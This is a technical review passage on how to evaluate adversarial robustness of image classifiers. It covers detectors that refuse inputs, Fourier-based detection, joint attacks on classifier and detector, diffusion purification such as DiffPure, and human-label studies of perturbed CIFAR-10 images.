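Dummy classes also flag suspected attacks, but a DUCAT system still gives every image a class. Other defences refuse suspicious images, for instance by passing them to a person. Some use a separate detector that computes a suspicion score $s(x)$ for each image and refuses those that score above a threshold $\tau$. *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2019) instead trains the classifier to give low confidence on attacked images and refuses any image whose highest class probability is too low. A third design gives the network an extra output that stands for refusal.

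### Accepted and misclassified

Write $\bot$ for a refusal and $F$ for the whole system. An attack succeeds only if the system accepts the altered image and gives it a wrong class:

$$F(x+\delta) \notin \{y, \bot\}.$$

With a separate detector, the margin must be negative and the suspicion score must be no higher than the threshold. Ties aside, both hold exactly when

$$\max\big(m(x+\delta),\; s(x+\delta) - \tau\big) < 0.$$

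A system that refused every image would never make such an error. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, therefore counts an image as robust only if the system also accepts the unaltered version and classifies it correctly.

AutoAttack checks only the margin. Take four images that the system accepts and classifies correctly when unaltered, and a threshold of 0.5:

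| | What AutoAttack finds | AutoAttack's count | Count after running the detector on that result | Does an accepted error exist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | Margin −2.0, score 0.9 | Broken | Robust | No |
| Image 2 | Margin −2.0, score 0.9 | Broken | Robust | Yes, with margin −0.1 and score 0.3 |
| Image 3 | Margin −1.5, score 0.2 | Broken | Broken | Yes |
| Image 4 | No error | Robust | Robust | No |
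| Robust accuracy | | 25% | 75% | 50% |

AutoAttack alone gives 25%, which is too low because it counts image 1 as broken even though the system refuses every altered version that would cause an error. Running the detector on AutoAttack's results gives 75%, which is too high because AutoAttack isn't designed to lower the suspicion score and so misses the less conspicuous change that breaks image 2. The same two mistakes occur if refusal is an extra output of the network, because AutoAttack counts a refusal as a successful attack.

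### A Fourier detector against AutoAttack

Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2021), in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, argue that AutoAttack at 8/255 is "unrealistically strong", because it changes images so much that a simple detector catches nearly all of them. They use a detector that Harder, Pfreundt and colleagues (2021), in *SpectralDefense*, had introduced. It applies a Fourier transform, which rewrites each colour channel $X$ of an $N$-by-$N$ image as a sum of waves:

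$$\mathcal{F}(X)(l,k) = \sum_{m,n=0}^{N-1} e^{-2\pi i (lm+kn)/N}\, X(m,n).$$

The magnitude $|\mathcal{F}(X)(l,k)|$ measures how strongly one wave pattern is present. An attack's changes look random in the pixels but often leave a regular trace in these magnitudes. The black-box version of the detector feeds the magnitudes to a simple classifier such as a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. The white-box version also uses the attacked network's intermediate outputs. Harder and colleagues trained a separate detector for each attack on equal numbers of attacked and original images.

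Lorenz and colleagues attacked WideResNet-28-10 networks that had no adversarial training. They used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, reduced versions of ImageNet, and CelebA-HQ, a set of celebrity portraits that they sorted into four hair colours. Besides AutoAttack and PGD, they ran DeepFool and the C&W attack, which both look for the smallest change that causes an error. They measured the attack success rate under defence (ASRD):

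$$\text{ASRD} = \text{attack success rate without the detector} \times \text{share of attacked images the detector misses}.$$

These are the results in per cent for 32×32-pixel images, with the black-box detector first and the white-box detector second. Both detectors use random forests.

| | AutoAttack | PGD | DeepFool | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.00 / 0.33 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 53.33 / 47.00 | 42.67 / 40.67 |
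| CIFAR-100 | 0.33 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 46.00 / 54.00 | 10.33 / 55.00 |
| ImageNet | 11.00 / 0.33 | 11.67 / 0.67 | 53.00 / 52.00 | 48.33 / 51.33 |
| CelebA-HQ | 21.67 / 9.67 | 27.89 / 8.18 | 52.00 / 49.33 | 52.33 / 40.67 |

Without the detector, AutoAttack, DeepFool and C&W all succeeded on every image. Shah, Khakhi and colleagues found a similar contrast in *Frequency Centric Defense Mechanisms against Adversarial Examples* (2021). Their Fourier detector was 99% accurate on FGSM and PGD images from CIFAR-10 but only 50% accurate on DeepFool and C&W images from ImageNet.

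An ASRD near 50% usually means that the detector is guessing. The published scores are consistent with a test set of 300 attacked and 300 clean images. If that was the test set, the white-box CIFAR-10 detector flagged 53% of the DeepFool images and 50% of the clean ones. ASRD ignores false alarms on clean images. The black-box detector that missed no AutoAttack images on CIFAR-10 flagged about 8% of clean images, and its ImageNet counterpart flagged 34%. One detector, a logistic regression trained on DeepFool images of 128 by 128 pixels, missed no attacks because it flagged every image, including the clean ones. The formula would give it an ASRD of zero, though Lorenz and colleagues leave that entry blank.

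PGD was about as easy to detect as AutoAttack, so the objection applies to both. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a comparison of image classifiers, cites the paper's criticism as one reason for using FGSM and PGD instead of AutoAttack as its main test, but the switch does not make the attacks harder to detect.

The AutoAttack column also gives little information about two of its four attacks, FAB and Square Attack, because Auto-PGD probably breaks nearly every image on a network without adversarial training and leaves few for them. *Detecting AutoAttack Perturbations in the Frequency Domain* (Lorenz, Harder and colleagues, 2021) tested the four attacks separately on CIFAR-10. It reports F1 scores, which combine the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. Guessing scores about 50. The black-box detector scored 94 and 91 on the two versions of Auto-PGD, but only 64 on Square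 Attack and 60 on FAB, which looks for small changes as DeepFool does.

The size of the change seems to matter more than the choice of attack. Lorenz and colleagues repeated the AutoAttack experiment with smaller budgets, and these are the CIFAR-10 results for the white-box detector:

| Budget | Success without the detector | ASRD |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 100.00 | 0.33 |
| 4/255 | 100.00 | 2.67 |
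| 2/255 | 94.41 | 15.11 |
| 1/255 | 56.39 | 18.79 |

An attacker with a larger budget can still make any smaller change, so raising the budget can never lower the best possible success rate against a fixed system. ASRD falls here as the budget grows because AutoAttack tends to use the whole budget. Lorenz and colleagues conclude that other attacks outperform AutoAttack even at its best budget. That holds on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels, AutoAttack with a budget of 1/255 reached an ASRD of 54.64% against the black-box detector, compared with 48.33% for DeepFool and 46.00% for C&W.

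### Larger images

Lorenz and colleagues also argue that CIFAR-10 results do not carry over to larger images. With a budget of 8/255 and the black-box detector, AutoAttack's ASRD on ImageNet fell from 11.00% at 32 by 32 pixels to 4.33% at 64 by 64 and 0.67% at 128 by 128. On CelebA-HQ it fell from 21.67% to 5.67% and then to zero. DeepFool and C&W stayed near 50% at most sizes. A second table lists 23.00% for the largest CelebA-HQ images at 8/255 and zero at 4/255. Those two rows are probably swapped, since the smaller change should be harder to detect.

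The budget explains part of the trend. A 128 by 128 pixel image has 16 times as many colour values as a 32 by 32 pixel image, so changing every value by eight levels makes the total change four times as large under the $\ell_2$ norm. At RobustBench's ImageNet budget of 4/255, the decline was smaller, from 27.32% to 17.00%. The experiments support the claim that the same $\ell_\infty$ budget produces more detectable changes on larger images. They don't show that a defence's robust accuracy or rank would change with image size, because Lorenz and colleagues did not compare adversarially trained networks.

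### Attacking the classifier and the detector together

Evaluations usually assume that the attacker knows the defence, so a detector has to be tested against attacks designed to evade it. Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten detectors in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017). The obvious method is to minimise a weighted sum of a classifier loss and a detector loss, but the weight is hard to choose. If the detector loss counts for too much, the attack keeps lowering a suspicion score that is already low enough while the classifier still gives the right answer.

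Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, avoid the weight by working on one goal at a time. While the image is not yet in the class they want, each step follows the classifier's gradient, and afterwards it follows the detector's. In the orthogonal version, the step also leaves out whatever would interfere with the other goal. If $a$ is the gradient for the current goal and $b$ the gradient for the other, the attack uses

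$$a - \frac{a \cdot b}{b \cdot b}\, b.$$

With $a = (3, 4)$ and $b = (0, 1)$, the result is $(3, 0)$. A small step in that direction makes progress on the current goal and leaves the other almost unchanged.

One of their targets was the Honeypot defence, which trains hidden patterns into a network so that attacks move towards them. The detector then compares the network's internal activity with the activity each pattern is known to produce. Against single-step FGSM, the detector had an area under the curve of 0.994, where 1 means perfect separation of attacked and clean images and 0.5 means guessing. The original paper had reported a 2% success rate for attacks with a budget of 0.01. At the same budget, the joint attack succeeded every time when the threshold was set to refuse 5% of clean images, and 93% of the time even when the detector refused half of them.

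Three other detectors did little better at the same 5% false-alarm rate. The table gives the better of the group's two attack versions.

| Detector | Original evaluation, budget 0.01 | Joint attack, budget 0.01 | Joint attack, budget 0.031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | 2% | 100% | 100% |
| Dense Layer Analysis | at most 13% | 83% | 100% |
| Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector | at most 9% | 93% | 100% |
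| Steganalysis | 3% | 99% | 100% |

Each attack had to make the model predict one randomly chosen wrong class, which is harder than causing an error of any kind. The steganalysis result is weaker evidence about the published detector, because Bryniarski and colleagues rebuilt it with a small neural network in place of the original classifier.

Harder and colleagues leave open the question of attacks designed to evade their Fourier detector, and Lorenz and colleagues do not test such an attack. The Fourier magnitudes and the logistic regression have usable gradients, so the joint attack would apply directly. A random forest has no usable gradients, so an attacker would need BPDA or a black-box search.

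Some later defences include such attacks from the start. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) trains the detector on images optimised against it. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026) tests its defence with three purpose-built attacks, one aimed at the detection module, and reports the result of the strongest.

### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

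Tramèr proves that a good detector can be turned into a good classifier that never refuses. If a system with refusal is robust on 90% of images at a distance of $\epsilon$, the new classifier is robust on at least 90% at $\epsilon/2$. It handles a possibly attacked image $\hat{x}$ in two steps:

1. Run the original system on $\hat{x}$. If the system accepts the image, return its answer.
2. If it refuses, search all images within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for one that the system accepts, and return the answer for that image.

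Suppose the original system is robust on an image $x$, and an attacker moves $x$ by at most $\epsilon/2$ to get $\hat{x}$. The search in step 2 always finds an image, because $x$ itself is within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ and the system accepts it. Any image the search finds is at most $\epsilon/2 + \epsilon/2 = \epsilon$ away from $x$, and the system correctly classifies every image it accepts within that distance, so the new classifier's answer is correct. A similar construction turns a classifier that is robust at $\epsilon/2$ into a detector that is robust at $\epsilon$.

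Claims about detectors can therefore be compared with the better-tested results for classifiers. Tramèr examined 14 published detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any known at the time. One paper claimed 75% robust accuracy for a CIFAR-10 detector under an $\ell_2$ budget of 2.9. That implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30%. Most of the 14 evaluations had used only fixed attacks.

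The same check casts doubt on the Fourier detector as a defence. Tramèr bounds the share of images on which a system is not robust by adding the classifier's clean error, the share of clean images the detector refuses and the share of attacks it misses. In Lorenz and colleagues' earlier paper, these are about 6%, 4% and 0% for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. If no attack could do better than AutoAttack, the system would be robust on about 90% of images, and the reduction would give a classifier with about 90% robust accuracy at 4/255. The best adversarially trained classifier in Tramèr's comparison, trained without extra data, reached about 79%. The Fourier system, which combines a network without adversarial training and a random forest, is unlikely to have beaten it by 11 points.

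The reduction ignores how much computation it requires. Step 2 searches a vast set of images, and no practical method is sure to find an accepted one for a deep network. A fast, robust detector could therefore exist even if no equally fast robust classifier did. Tramèr still considers the comparison informative, because a lack of training data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computation does.

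However, extra computation can help in principle. In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) construct a task in which a defence that computes more after seeing the input is provably stronger than any fixed model with the same training budget. Their proof relies on cryptographic assumptions and on the task having many valid answers per input, so the result is only indirect evidence about image classifiers.

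### Reporting robust accuracy with refusals

Tramèr's measure does not penalize refusing an altered image, however small the change. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, object that refusals can be disruptive, for example when a self-driving car refuses a slightly altered speed-limit sign and a person has to step in. They tested Stutz and colleagues' method on MNIST, allowing changes of up to 0.4. It refused only 1.82% of clean images and had 75.50% robust accuracy by Tramèr's measure. But for 99.30% of the test images, a change of at most 0.02, about five gray levels, was enough to make it refuse.

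Chen and colleagues therefore count refusals as errors up to a fraction $\alpha$ of the budget and allow them beyond it. At $\alpha = 0$ this is Tramèr's measure, and at $\alpha = 1$ it is ordinary robust accuracy, with every refusal counted as an error. The evaluator needs two attacks, one that looks for a refusal within $\alpha\epsilon$ and one that looks for an accepted error within $\epsilon$. The following CIFAR-10 results, in per cent, are for a budget of 8/255 and thresholds that refuse about 5% of the clean images the classifier gets right:

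| System | $\alpha = 0$ | $\alpha = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|
| Stutz and colleagues' method | 27.7 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial training, refusing at low confidence | 50.0 | 49.9 |
| Adversarial training, refusing if a nearby image gets a different class | 56.7 | 56.7 |

At $\alpha = 0.05$, the change is at most 0.4 of a level. An ordinary image file cannot store a change that small, so the zero applies only to systems that accept unrounded values.

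An evaluation should fix one threshold for clean and attacked images and report these figures together:

- the share of clean images that the system refuses, with the share it would have classified correctly;
- clean accuracy over all test images, with refusals counted as errors;
- robust accuracy with refusals of altered images allowed, measured with a joint attack;
- robust accuracy with all refusals counted as errors, measured with an attack that also tries to cause refusals.

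Suppose a system refuses 30 of 1,000 clean images and misclassifies 70, so its clean accuracy is 90%. A joint attack then causes accepted errors on 250 of the other 900, which leaves 65% robust accuracy if the system may refuse attacked images. If a second attack can force refusals on 150 of the remaining 650, robust accuracy is 50% when those refusals count as errors. Only the 50% figure is directly comparable with the robust accuracy of a classifier that always answers. Stutz and colleagues compute accuracy only on the images that the system accepts. Clean accuracy would then be 900 out of 970, or 92.8%, and refusing more difficult images would raise it further.

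## Diffusion purification: when the same image gets different answers

Unlike detectors, which reject suspicious images, purifiers try to remove the attacker's changes before the image reaches the classifier. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced DiffPure, which purifies images with a diffusion model, a neural network trained to remove random noise from images a little at a time. DiffPure draws new noise on every run, so the same image can get different answers. Because the sign of the margin then depends on chance, "broken" needs a new definition.

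### How DiffPure cleans an image

DiffPure works with an existing classifier and needs no retraining. It has three steps:

1. Mix the image with random noise.
2. Run the diffusion model in reverse, which removes the noise in many small steps and adds a little fresh noise at each one.
3. Give the result to the classifier.

The first step computes

$$x_{\text{noisy}} = \sqrt{\alpha}\, x + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\;\varepsilon,$$

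where $\varepsilon$ is a list of independent draws from a normal distribution. With the usual CIFAR-10 setting, $\alpha$ is about 0.90, so the noise has a weight of about 0.32. Diffusion models usually rescale colour values to run from −1 to 1, and on that scale the noise has a standard deviation of about 41 of the 255 levels, five times the attacker's budget of eight.

Nie and colleagues prove that the distributions of attacked and clean images become more alike as the noise grows, but this doesn't guarantee that any particular attacked image comes back harmless. More noise also erases more of the picture. *NADD* (2026) calls it a purification error when the model restores a noisy image as a member of another class.

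On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, Nie and colleagues reported 70.64% robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

### What "broken" can mean

Write $\omega$ for all the noise drawn in one run. The margin is now $m(x, \omega)$, and each image has an error rate

$$p(x) = \Pr_\omega\big[m(x, \omega) < 0\big].$$

An evaluator can use this in at least three ways:

- **One run.** Run the system once and count the image as broken if the answer is wrong. An image passes with probability $1-p$.
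- **Average.** Run the system many times and credit the image with its share of correct answers, which approaches $1-p$.
- **At least one error in $n$ runs.** Count the image as broken if any of the $n$ answers is wrong. It passes with probability $(1-p)^n$.

The defender can also change the decision rule by running the system several times and returning the majority answer.

| Error rate per run | Passes one check | At least one error in 10 runs | At least one error in 20 runs | Majority of 11 runs wrong |
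|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 10% | 18% | under 0.1% |
| 10% | 90% | 65% | 88% | under 0.1% |
| 30% | 70% | 97% | 99.9% | 8% |
| 60% | 40% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 75% |

If the defense misclassifies an image 10% of the time, it will usually classify it correctly in a single run, but the probability of at least one error in 20 runs is $1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 0.88$.

Average accuracy doesn't show how errors are spread across images. Suppose one system always misclassifies the same 100 of 1,000 images and never the others, while a second misclassifies each image in 10% of runs. Both average 90%. If an image counts as broken after one error in 20 runs, the first system still scores 90% and the second about 12%.

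*DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) ran DiffPure ten times on each attacked image and got both right and wrong answers for 46.3% of the images. Evaluating with a single run overstated DiffPure's robustness to ten submissions by 17.9 points. The answers also varied on clean images, which DiffPure classified correctly 90.98% of the time on average, but only 76.56% of them were classified correctly in all ten runs. A robustness score that counts any error in ten runs as a failure should therefore be compared with the 76.56%.

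### AutoAttack's single check

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, traced part of DiffPure's high score to the fact that AutoAttack judges each altered image on a single run. Suppose the search visits point A, which fools the system in 20% of runs, and point B, which fools it in 70%. If the most recent wrong answer happened at A, Auto-PGD returns A and discards B. The system then has an 80% chance of classifying A correctly in AutoAttack's final check.

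Liu and colleagues' modified code, *AutoAttackFix*, checks each point 20 times. Point A would produce about four errors and point B about 14, so the code would keep B. They compared the official and modified code on 1,024 CIFAR-10 images, using the rand settings, and added an ordinary 20-step PGD attack that averages ten gradients per step. They also built two variants of DiffPure from a smaller diffusion model. The DDPM variant draws noise at every denoising step, while the DDIM variant draws it only at the start.

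| System and norm | AutoAttack, one check | AutoAttack, 20 checks | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, $\ell_\infty$ | 62.11 | 56.25 | 55.96 |
| DDPM variant, $\ell_\infty$ | 57.81 | 46.88 | 48.63 |
| DDIM variant, $\ell_\infty$ | 50.20 | 40.62 | 44.73 |
| DiffPure, $\ell_2$ | 81.84 | 76.37 | 75.78 |
| DDPM variant, $\ell_2$ | 71.68 | 71.09 | 72.27 |
| DDIM variant, $\ell_2$ | 77.15 | 70.70 | 71.68 |

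The extra checks lowered accuracy by 0.6 to 10.9 points. The repaired AutoAttack took nearly 25 hours on the DDPM variant, five times as long as PGD, so the other experiments used PGD.

As described, the 20 runs are used to choose the best candidate. If an image had instead counted as broken after one error in 20 runs, the scores would have fallen much further.

### Gradients through the purifier

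A white-box attack on DiffPure has to compute gradients through about 100 denoising steps. Ordinary software stores the internal values of every step, which takes more memory than most graphics cards have. Researchers have used four ways around this:

- **BPDA** treats the purifier as if it returned its input unchanged when computing the gradient. This takes little memory but ignores what the purifier does.
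- **The adjoint method**, which Nie and colleagues used, solves a second equation backwards to recover the gradient. It is exact in theory, but numerical errors can spoil it.
- **A surrogate** removes the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, so that ordinary software can compute its gradient. The gradient is exact for the surrogate and approximate for the real purifier.
- **Checkpointing** stores only the image after each step and recomputes the rest when needed. It gives the exact gradient in return for extra computation.

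Lee and Kim (2023) compared the adjoint and surrogate methods in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, using PGD with averaged gradients. DiffPure had 74.38% robust accuracy with the adjoint method and 46.84% with the surrogate. The attack and the defence were the same in both tests, so the difference of 27.5 points comes from the gradients. With BPDA, accuracy was 81.45%. For GDMP, a purifier that steers each denoising step towards the input image, accuracy was 75.59% with BPDA and 24.06% with the surrogate.

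Their test of SODEF, a defence that also relies on a numerical solver but does not use diffusion, shows how misleading the adjoint method can be. With adjoint gradients, SODEF scored 57.76% under AutoAttack, apparently four points better than its underlying classifier's 53.69%. With direct gradients, it scored 49.28%, four points worse than the classifier alone.

Lee and Kim also ran AutoAttack on DiffPure and got a score of 63.60%, 17 points higher than with PGD. The single check probably explains only part of this gap, since fixing it lowered DiffPure's score by six points in Liu and colleagues' test. For diffusion purifiers, Lee and Kim recommend replacing AutoAttack with PGD that averages gradients, computed directly through the whole system if memory allows and through a surrogate otherwise.

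Checkpointing can also go wrong. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) reports errors in earlier implementations. In one, rounding gave the recomputed steps slightly different time values from the original steps, so the gradient belonged to a slightly different calculation. Others missed part of the gradient in purifiers that use the input as a guide. This omission mattered most for MimicDiffusion, which builds its output from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance. Its published robust accuracy was 92.67%. With the missing gradients restored, only 2.73% of images survived when a single misclassification in 128 runs counted as a break, and 25.78% survived under a majority vote.

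### DiffPure's scores since 2022

These are results for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255. *ADBM* (2024) proposes a newer purifier and retests DiffPure for comparison.

| Evaluation | Attack | How it scores an image | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | AutoAttack, adjoint gradients | One run | 70.64 |
| Lee and Kim | PGD, surrogate gradients | One run | 46.84 |
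| Liu and colleagues | PGD, 20 steps | One run | 55.96 |
| Liu and colleagues | PGD, 200 steps | One run | 48.93 |
| *ADBM* | PGD, exact gradients | Not specified | 45.83 |
| Kassis and colleagues | AutoAttack, corrected gradients | One run | 48.05 |
| Wang, Fu and colleagues | DiffHammer | Average of ten runs | 42.54 |
| Wang, Fu and colleagues | DiffHammer | Any error in ten runs | 22.66 |
| Kassis and colleagues | AutoAttack, corrected gradients | Majority of ten runs | 39.45 |
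| Kassis and colleagues | AutoAttack, corrected gradients | Any error in ten runs | 17.19 |

The evaluations use different classifiers and test images, so small differences between their results mean little. Still, several groups using different gradient methods and enough attack steps arrived at 46% to 49%. The original 70.64% was therefore more than 20 points too high, even for an attacker with a single try. Most of that error came from inaccurate gradients and too weak a search. Changing the success criterion lowers robust accuracy by about another 20 points, as seen in the two DiffHammer rows, which use the same attack.

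Kassis and colleagues credit their gradients with a larger improvement than the table supports. They compare their score of 48.05% with the 62.11% that Liu and colleagues got from the unrepaired AutoAttack, but Liu and colleagues had already reached 48.93% with a longer PGD attack. The corrected gradients did reach a similar score in only ten steps. In another comparison, Kassis and colleagues report 30.86% against 56.25%. They count any error in 20 runs as a break and attribute the same rule to Liu and colleagues, who describe using the 20 runs only to select the candidate. Much of this 25-point difference may therefore come from the stricter criterion.

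The 17.19% also needs careful interpretation because Kassis and colleagues check ten runs at every step of the attack and stop at the first error. Over 100 steps, that can mean as many as 1,000 runs per image. An image with a constant error rate of 1% would almost certainly fail at some point during the attack, but ten runs of the finished image would produce an error only about 10% of the time. An evaluator can avoid this problem by finalizing the altered image before scoring it on fresh noise. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) does this with 32 new draws for three purifiers, and the scores stay within 2.6 points of the originals. It also continues the attack to check whether the search has finished, which lowered one purifier's accuracy by a further 15 points.

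Researchers disagree about how to combine the gradients from different runs. Wang, Fu and colleagues argue that averaging can fail because different noise draws may call for opposite changes to the image. If half the runs push a colour value up and half push it down equally, the average is zero and the attack stalls, though following either half could fool the system half the time. DiffHammer therefore gives more weight to runs that share a weakness. Kassis and colleagues reimplemented it with their own gradients and found no advantage under majority voting. It left 38.28% of images correctly classified, compared with 39.45% for the standard attack, a difference of three images out of 256. When any error counted, though, DiffHammer left 10.16% against 17.19%, or 18 fewer images. Kassis and colleagues attribute such gaps to chance, but a gap of 18 images is rather large for that explanation.

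Purification can even weaken a robust classifier. Wang, Fu and colleagues put DiffPure in front of a network adversarially trained with TRADES, which had 53.1% robust accuracy without it. With DiffPure, robust accuracy under the strongest attacks was 49.27% on average, and 31.82% when any error in ten runs counted as a failure.

### Random defences that plain PGD can break

DiffPure is random enough that averaging gradients helps the attack. With 20-step PGD, Liu and colleagues measured 69.04% robust accuracy using one gradient per step and 55.96% using ten. Many earlier defences, which randomly change the image or the network, had much less randomness. In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) retested five defences that other researchers had broken with averaged gradients, this time turning off the averaging and adjusting the number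 and size of the steps.

| Defence | Gradients per image, averaged | Attack success | Gradients per image, not averaged | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | 30,000 | 100% | 1,000 | 99.0% |
| Xie and colleagues | 30,000 | 100% | 200 | 100% |
| Dhillon and colleagues | 5,000 | 100% | 500 | 100% |
| Xiao and colleagues | 100,000 | 100% | 40,000 | 98.4% |
| Roth and colleagues | 4,000 | 100% | 4,000 | 96.1% |

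Plain PGD can succeed because, when its steps are small, the image barely changes from one step to the next, so the sum of many steps roughly follows the average gradient. Gao and colleagues saw the same with a simple defence that rotates each image by a random angle of up to 90 degrees either way. On 1,000 ImageNet images, 50 plain steps and ten steps with five gradients each both succeeded every time. The row for Xiao and colleagues appears to be the k-winners-take-all network, which isn't random, so its result concerns erratic gradients more than randomness.

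### What randomness costs an attacker

Liu and colleagues argue that randomness gives real protection as well as making evaluation harder. They attacked the DDPM variant while revealing different parts of its noise to the attacker:

| Noise the attacker knows | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 47.27 |
| Noise added at the start | 45.41 |
| Noise added during denoising | 35.25 |
| Both | 16.80 |

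About 30 of the 47 points depend on the attacker not knowing the noise. Random numbers drawn afresh for each input are a legitimate secret, so 47.27% is the right figure for one submission. It is still an upper bound, and a longer PGD attack reduced it to 41.02%. Liu and colleagues also had the attacker target 128 possible sets of noise at once. The resulting change to the image raised the loss much less than a change made for a single known set. This suggests that no single change works well against every draw, and that even perfect gradients would not remove all of the protection.

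Randomness also makes attacks slower. Liu and colleagues took about seven days on eight graphics cards to attack 1,024 ImageNet images with 200 steps and 20 gradients per step. *Keep It Real* (2025) reports attacking 16 images a day on an A100, a data-centre graphics card, for a purifier with only nine denoising steps. This slowness matters more to evaluators, who need hundreds of images for a reliable score, than to an attacker, who may need only one.

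The protection weakens if the attacker can resubmit the same image. With an error rate of 10%, the first success takes ten submissions on average, and 22 submissions give a 90% chance of at least one. Wang, Fu and colleagues give the example of a login system, where one success is enough and the defender can block the account after a set number of attempts. They advise testing with at least as many runs as the attacker will have attempts. Kassis and colleagues point out that spam and phishing filters often have no such limit. One-run accuracy is informative when the attacker has only one try or is heavily penalized for every failed attempt.

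A majority vote makes occasional errors much less useful to the attacker, but it multiplies the defender's computation and gives up some of the randomness. Gao and colleagues prove in a simple model that this can remove the whole benefit. Each input is a single number drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, centred on +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and the classifier looks only at its sign. If the attacker can shift the number by 0.5, their formulas give these results, with noise of standard deviation 1:

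| | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Share of correct answers that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |
| Noise, one run | 76.0% | 63.8% | 83.9% |
| Noise, vote over very many runs | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |

Gao and colleagues measure robustness by the last column, where noise helps slightly and voting removes that gain. But noise lowers ordinary robust accuracy even in a single run.

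This result doesn't fully carry over to DiffPure, which changes the image as well as adding noise. Liu and colleagues' classifier had 0% robust accuracy without a purifier, whereas Kassis and colleagues still measured 39.45% for DiffPure with a vote over ten runs. They reduced the voting system's robust accuracy to about 3% with a different attack, which makes smooth changes across neighbouring pixels and limits them by a measure of visual similarity. Those changes can exceed 8/255, so the 3% applies to a different threat model and can't replace the 39.45%.

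## Perturbed images that people also label differently

AutoAttack scores altered images against their original labels, which assumes that no change within $\epsilon$ alters what the picture shows. If the attack changes a blurry picture of a cat so that people would call it a dog, "dog" is a reasonable answer, but AutoAttack still counts the attack as a success.

Write $O(x)$ for the class that people see in an image. AutoAttack tests whether $F(x+\delta) \neq y$, while a real error means $F(x+\delta) \neq O(x+\delta)$. The two tests agree only while people still see the original class. These are the possibilities for a picture of a cat:

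| What people see after the change | Classifier's answer | AutoAttack's count | Is the answer right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | Cat | Robust | Yes |
| Cat | Dog | Broken | No |
| Dog | Dog | Broken | Yes |
| Dog | Cat | Robust | No |
| Nothing clear | Dog | Broken | No answer is right |

### A human study of the leading CIFAR-10 network

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained the network that leads the CIFAR-10 leaderboard with 73.71% robust accuracy at 8/255. They then collected the 2,629 of 10,000 test images that it got wrong under AutoAttack. Three members of the research group labelled both versions of each image, seeing the attacked one before the original, and marked their confidence as high or low. They worked at their own pace over several days. GPT-4, an OpenAI model that accepts images,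 labelled the attacked versions as a fourth participant.

People's accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images than on the originals, and each person's accuracy fell by at least 21%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people would average 90.46% on the whole test set, assuming they would classify the other 7,371 images correctly. That corresponds to about 64% on the 2,629 attacked images. GPT-4 got 44.12% of them right.

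The attack caused at most 6.6 of the missing 9.5 points, because a drop of 25% on 2,629 images is at most 657 images. People would have got about three images in a hundred wrong without the attack. Some of the images counted as attacked may also have been unaltered, because AutoAttack's standard code skips the 632 images that the network gets wrong without any attack.

### How many attacked images were invalid

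Bartoldson and colleagues call an attacked image valid if at least two of the four participants gave the original label, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid, or 27.7% of those in the study and 7.3% of the test set. The often-quoted figure of about 10% is the participants' average error rate.

In 39% of the invalid images, or about 284, most of the people chose the same wrong class as the network. Bartoldson and colleagues call these images deceptive. One was a picture of a horse that looked like a dog after it was perturbed. The rest of the invalid images are ambiguous, with no clear object, so the network's new answer is no more reasonable than the old one.

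Removing all 727 images from the test raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. Removing only the deceptive ones would raise it to 75.9%. Both corrections may be too large, because a smaller change might fool the network while people still choose the original label. Auto-PGD doesn't stop at the first error, so the images people saw may have been altered far more than necessary. The study did not search for smaller changes, but if they exist for all 727 images, the original 73.71% needs no correction.

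### The inferred ceiling near 90%

The same paper estimates how far adversarial training could go with unlimited resources. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of many sizes on different amounts of synthetic data and fitted a formula to the loss under attack:

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E.$$

Here $N$ is the number of network parameters and $D$ the number of training images. The first two terms shrink towards zero as the network and the dataset grow, but $E$ remains. For synthetic images of perfect quality, the fit gives $E = 0.48$. A second fit converts loss into accuracy:

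$$\text{accuracy} = 1.2575 - 0.7496\,L,$$

so a loss of 0.48 corresponds to 89.8%.

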